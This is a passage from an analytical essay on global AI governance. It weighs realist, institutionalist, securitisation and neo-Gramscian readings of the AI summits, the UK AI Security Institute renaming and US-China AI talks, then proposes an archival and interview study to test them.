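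Britain's complaint was nearly the opposite. A spokesperson said that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not address the harder questions about national security. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Downing Street insisted that its decision was not about the United States. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, however, found it hard to see what in the text the government could disagree with. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Washington had also just announced tariffs on steel, and Britain was trying to stay on good terms with Trump.

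A realist would say that Britain, a middle power, refused to sign the Paris text to avoid annoying the United States. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly timing, and Britain did sign other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Its stated reason also fits its wish since Bletchley for more attention to severe risks. The Paris text barely addressed frontier risk, so Britain could refuse it and still support the original project. The British refusal is therefore weak evidence against the hegemony thesis. The American refusal is stronger evidence, because Vance's speech shows that Washington was rejecting the project as well as the text.

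### From safety to security

Three days after the summit, at the Munich Security Conference, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

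People disagreed about how much had changed. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new remit a significant departure from the original. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute interpreted the change as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, which it considers risky because the models have security weaknesses.

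Weapons and cyberattacks had been on the agenda at Bletchley, so the core of the work continued. The government also still recognised loss of control as a risk. In a statement of 24 February, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks may come "from the models themselves". But the government dropped bias, one of the present harms that critics had wanted it to take more seriously.

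Securitisation theory explains this episode better than it explains the summits, because the same subject acquired a security label and partners in defence and policing. But the government announced no emergency powers, so even here only half of the theory's prediction holds. Realists would suspect that Britain changed the name to please Washington. CSIS reports that there were already rumours at the Paris summit that the American institute would soon drop "safety" from its name too. A file showing that British officials had planned the change before the American election of November 2024 would count heavily against the realist explanation.

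On the same day, Britain announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and research. The tie between a northern state and a frontier firm evidently didn't depend on the word "safety". This fits the claim that a bloc exists, but any government that wanted better software might have made a similar deal.

### Washington's statements in 2026

The American position on limits to AI was less consistent in 2026 than Vance's speech suggests. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports that official talks with China on AI resumed in May, after a break since 2024. The agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel followed four months later. On 29 September, the day of the voluntary White House accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". By 2 October, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to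 work with China on AI safety* (2026), he was rejecting appeals for cooperation with Beijing despite the progress made with Xi.

Trump rejected global AI rules in Shenzhen in November, saying that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). After the trip, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, Frudd reports. The understanding that humans must control major military uses of AI is also thin. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

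These statements reject limits written jointly by many countries but allow for loose ones that the United States can agree with its main rival and abandon at will. That is close to what realists expect of a leading power. Institutionalists can also claim some support, because two is the smallest possible group and these two states host nearly all the leading developers. Writing for RUSI in early 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that a major security incident might revive cooperation, and that it could begin with threats from non-state actors, since all the leading states have a great deal to protect from them. AI agents broke into outside systems in July 2026, and the incident channel followed in September. The prediction was weak, since Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote only that an incident "might" have this effect, but it was made before the event.

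The hegemony thesis fits the evidence less well. Its supporters would expect the leading state to seek other countries' agreement and to present its rules as good for all of them, but Trump used "globalist" as an insult. The United States did endorse the New Delhi declaration in February, but the endorsement did not commit it to any action.

### Why would a hegemonic state abandon its own project?

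Leading states have previously abandoned international arrangements they helped create. President Woodrow Wilson helped design the League of Nations, but the US Senate kept the country out of it. In 1971 President Nixon ended the exchange of dollars for gold, on which the Bretton Woods monetary system depended. Both events fall outside the periods that Cox counted as hegemonic. Under his theory, therefore, a leading state can abandon its own project, but doing so is a sign that hegemony is missing or failing.

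Frontier-risk governance may never have been an American project. Britain chose the subject, and Kamala Harris questioned its emphasis during the first summit. If so, the bloc's most powerful member never led the project, which would also weaken the hegemony thesis, but for a different reason.

Neo-Gramscians can give two better answers. One is that the project survived and only its content changed, from safety to technological leadership. Vance offered other countries the best technology and a partner to supply it, and Kratsios's export programmes later gave the offer some substance. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once the administration treats American primacy as a matter of national security, it can call any slowing of development dangerous. The state also still needs the firms. According to a report relayed by IANS, Washington's pursuit of primacy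 will depend on the companies' own assurances until the government can assess their systems independently.

This answer keeps the claim that a bloc exists but gives up the original thesis, which was about governing frontier risk. If promoting safety and attacking it both count as the project, nothing the American government says about safety can be evidence for or against the thesis. Supporters could repair this by stating in advance what stays constant. They might predict that the United States will give up something of value to keep other countries willing to use its technology, for instance by accepting European rules on American companies. Vance's threat over such rules is early evidence against that prediction.

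The other answer is that consent gave way to dominance. On this account, many governments did accept northern leadership in 2023 and 2024, but the United States has since relied more on threats and on its control of chips and models. In Cox's terms, dominance is no longer hegemony, so the thesis would describe only the roughly fifteen months between Bletchley and Paris, not the present.

Researchers can test the second answer as it stands. If consent existed and then declined, officials who privately called the arrangements fair in 2023 should have stopped doing so after early 2025. More of them should also have begun to comply only under pressure and to look for other suppliers. Realists would expect some of the same behaviour, since weaker states often protect themselves against a threatening power, but they would not expect the earlier belief in fairness to have mattered. Kenya, Brazil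 and Indonesia backed Bletchley and have since joined China's AI organisation, but that alone doesn't show whether they lost faith in northern leadership or never had any.

### A study that could decide

Tallberg and colleagues noted in 2023 that research on global AI governance was mostly descriptive and had largely failed to explain why the arrangements took the form they did. According to Bode's *AI Technologies and International Relations*, broader research on AI and international relations has concentrated on the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. In a better test of the hegemony thesis, researchers from each theoretical camp would first write down how probable their theory makes each possible finding, before reading any documents, so that nobody could adjust a prediction to fit the result.

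A test would start with the records of how officials prepared the summits, because most of the bargaining is over before the leaders arrive and public declarations reveal little of it. For Paris, EU governments opened a written vote on the statement on 5 February 2025, extended it twice and finished it the next evening, with every delegation in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The summit opened four days later. Successive drafts and each government's comments would show who asked to remove the mention of existential risk, and whether it was in the text before Washington objected.

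Internal memos would be even more useful, because they give reasons. The theories lead us to expect different ones:

- Under the hegemony thesis, southern officials would drop earlier demands and recommend the text as fair, while northern officials discussed what they could concede to keep them willing.
- Realists would expect memos about keeping ahead of China or avoiding American retaliation.
- Institutionalists would expect discussion of which countries can test models, how to share information and when to let others in.
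- If securitisation theory is right, officials would be asking for money or powers on the grounds that ordinary procedures are too slow.

Interviews could fill gaps in the files. Suitable interviewees include members of the working group on governance that met for seven months before the Paris summit. Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, count 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups among its members. Researchers should also speak to governments outside the group, and to some that signed at Bletchley but not in New Delhi, such as Nigeria and Türkiye. Interviewers would ask what each government had wanted, what it thought would happen if it refused, and whether it considered the outcome fair. Because officials now know what Trump did later, they may remember doubts they never had.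 Where a memory conflicts with a memo written at the time, researchers should usually trust the memo.

The last part of the study would compare AI with nuclear energy. This is a good comparison because nuclear energy also had few suppliers and raised fears of catastrophe, but governments owned it in the 1940s. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which failed. Research cited by Tallberg and colleagues emphasises mistrust and states' fear of being exploited by others. If nuclear negotiators excluded weaker states and protected the leaders much as the AI summits did, the pattern can probably be explained without private firms. If the AI texts repeatedly spare companies at points where the nuclear rules restrained the technology's owners, the hegemony thesis gains support. The comparison is imperfect because the UN had only 55 members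 at the end of 1946 and most of Africa was still under colonial rule.

The internet address system would make a useful second comparison. The United States played a dominant role there too, alongside powerful companies, but hardly anyone claimed that the system threatened human survival, and the US government gave up its formal oversight in 2016. If southern governments accepted northern leadership of the address system just as readily, talk of catastrophe did less to win their consent to the AI summits than the critics suppose.

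Company records would be the hardest to obtain, and without them the study might not show whether the firms wanted the outcome they got. But consent depends on what governments believed, and a few ministries in Nairobi, Jakarta and Brasília probably hold most of the evidence about that.
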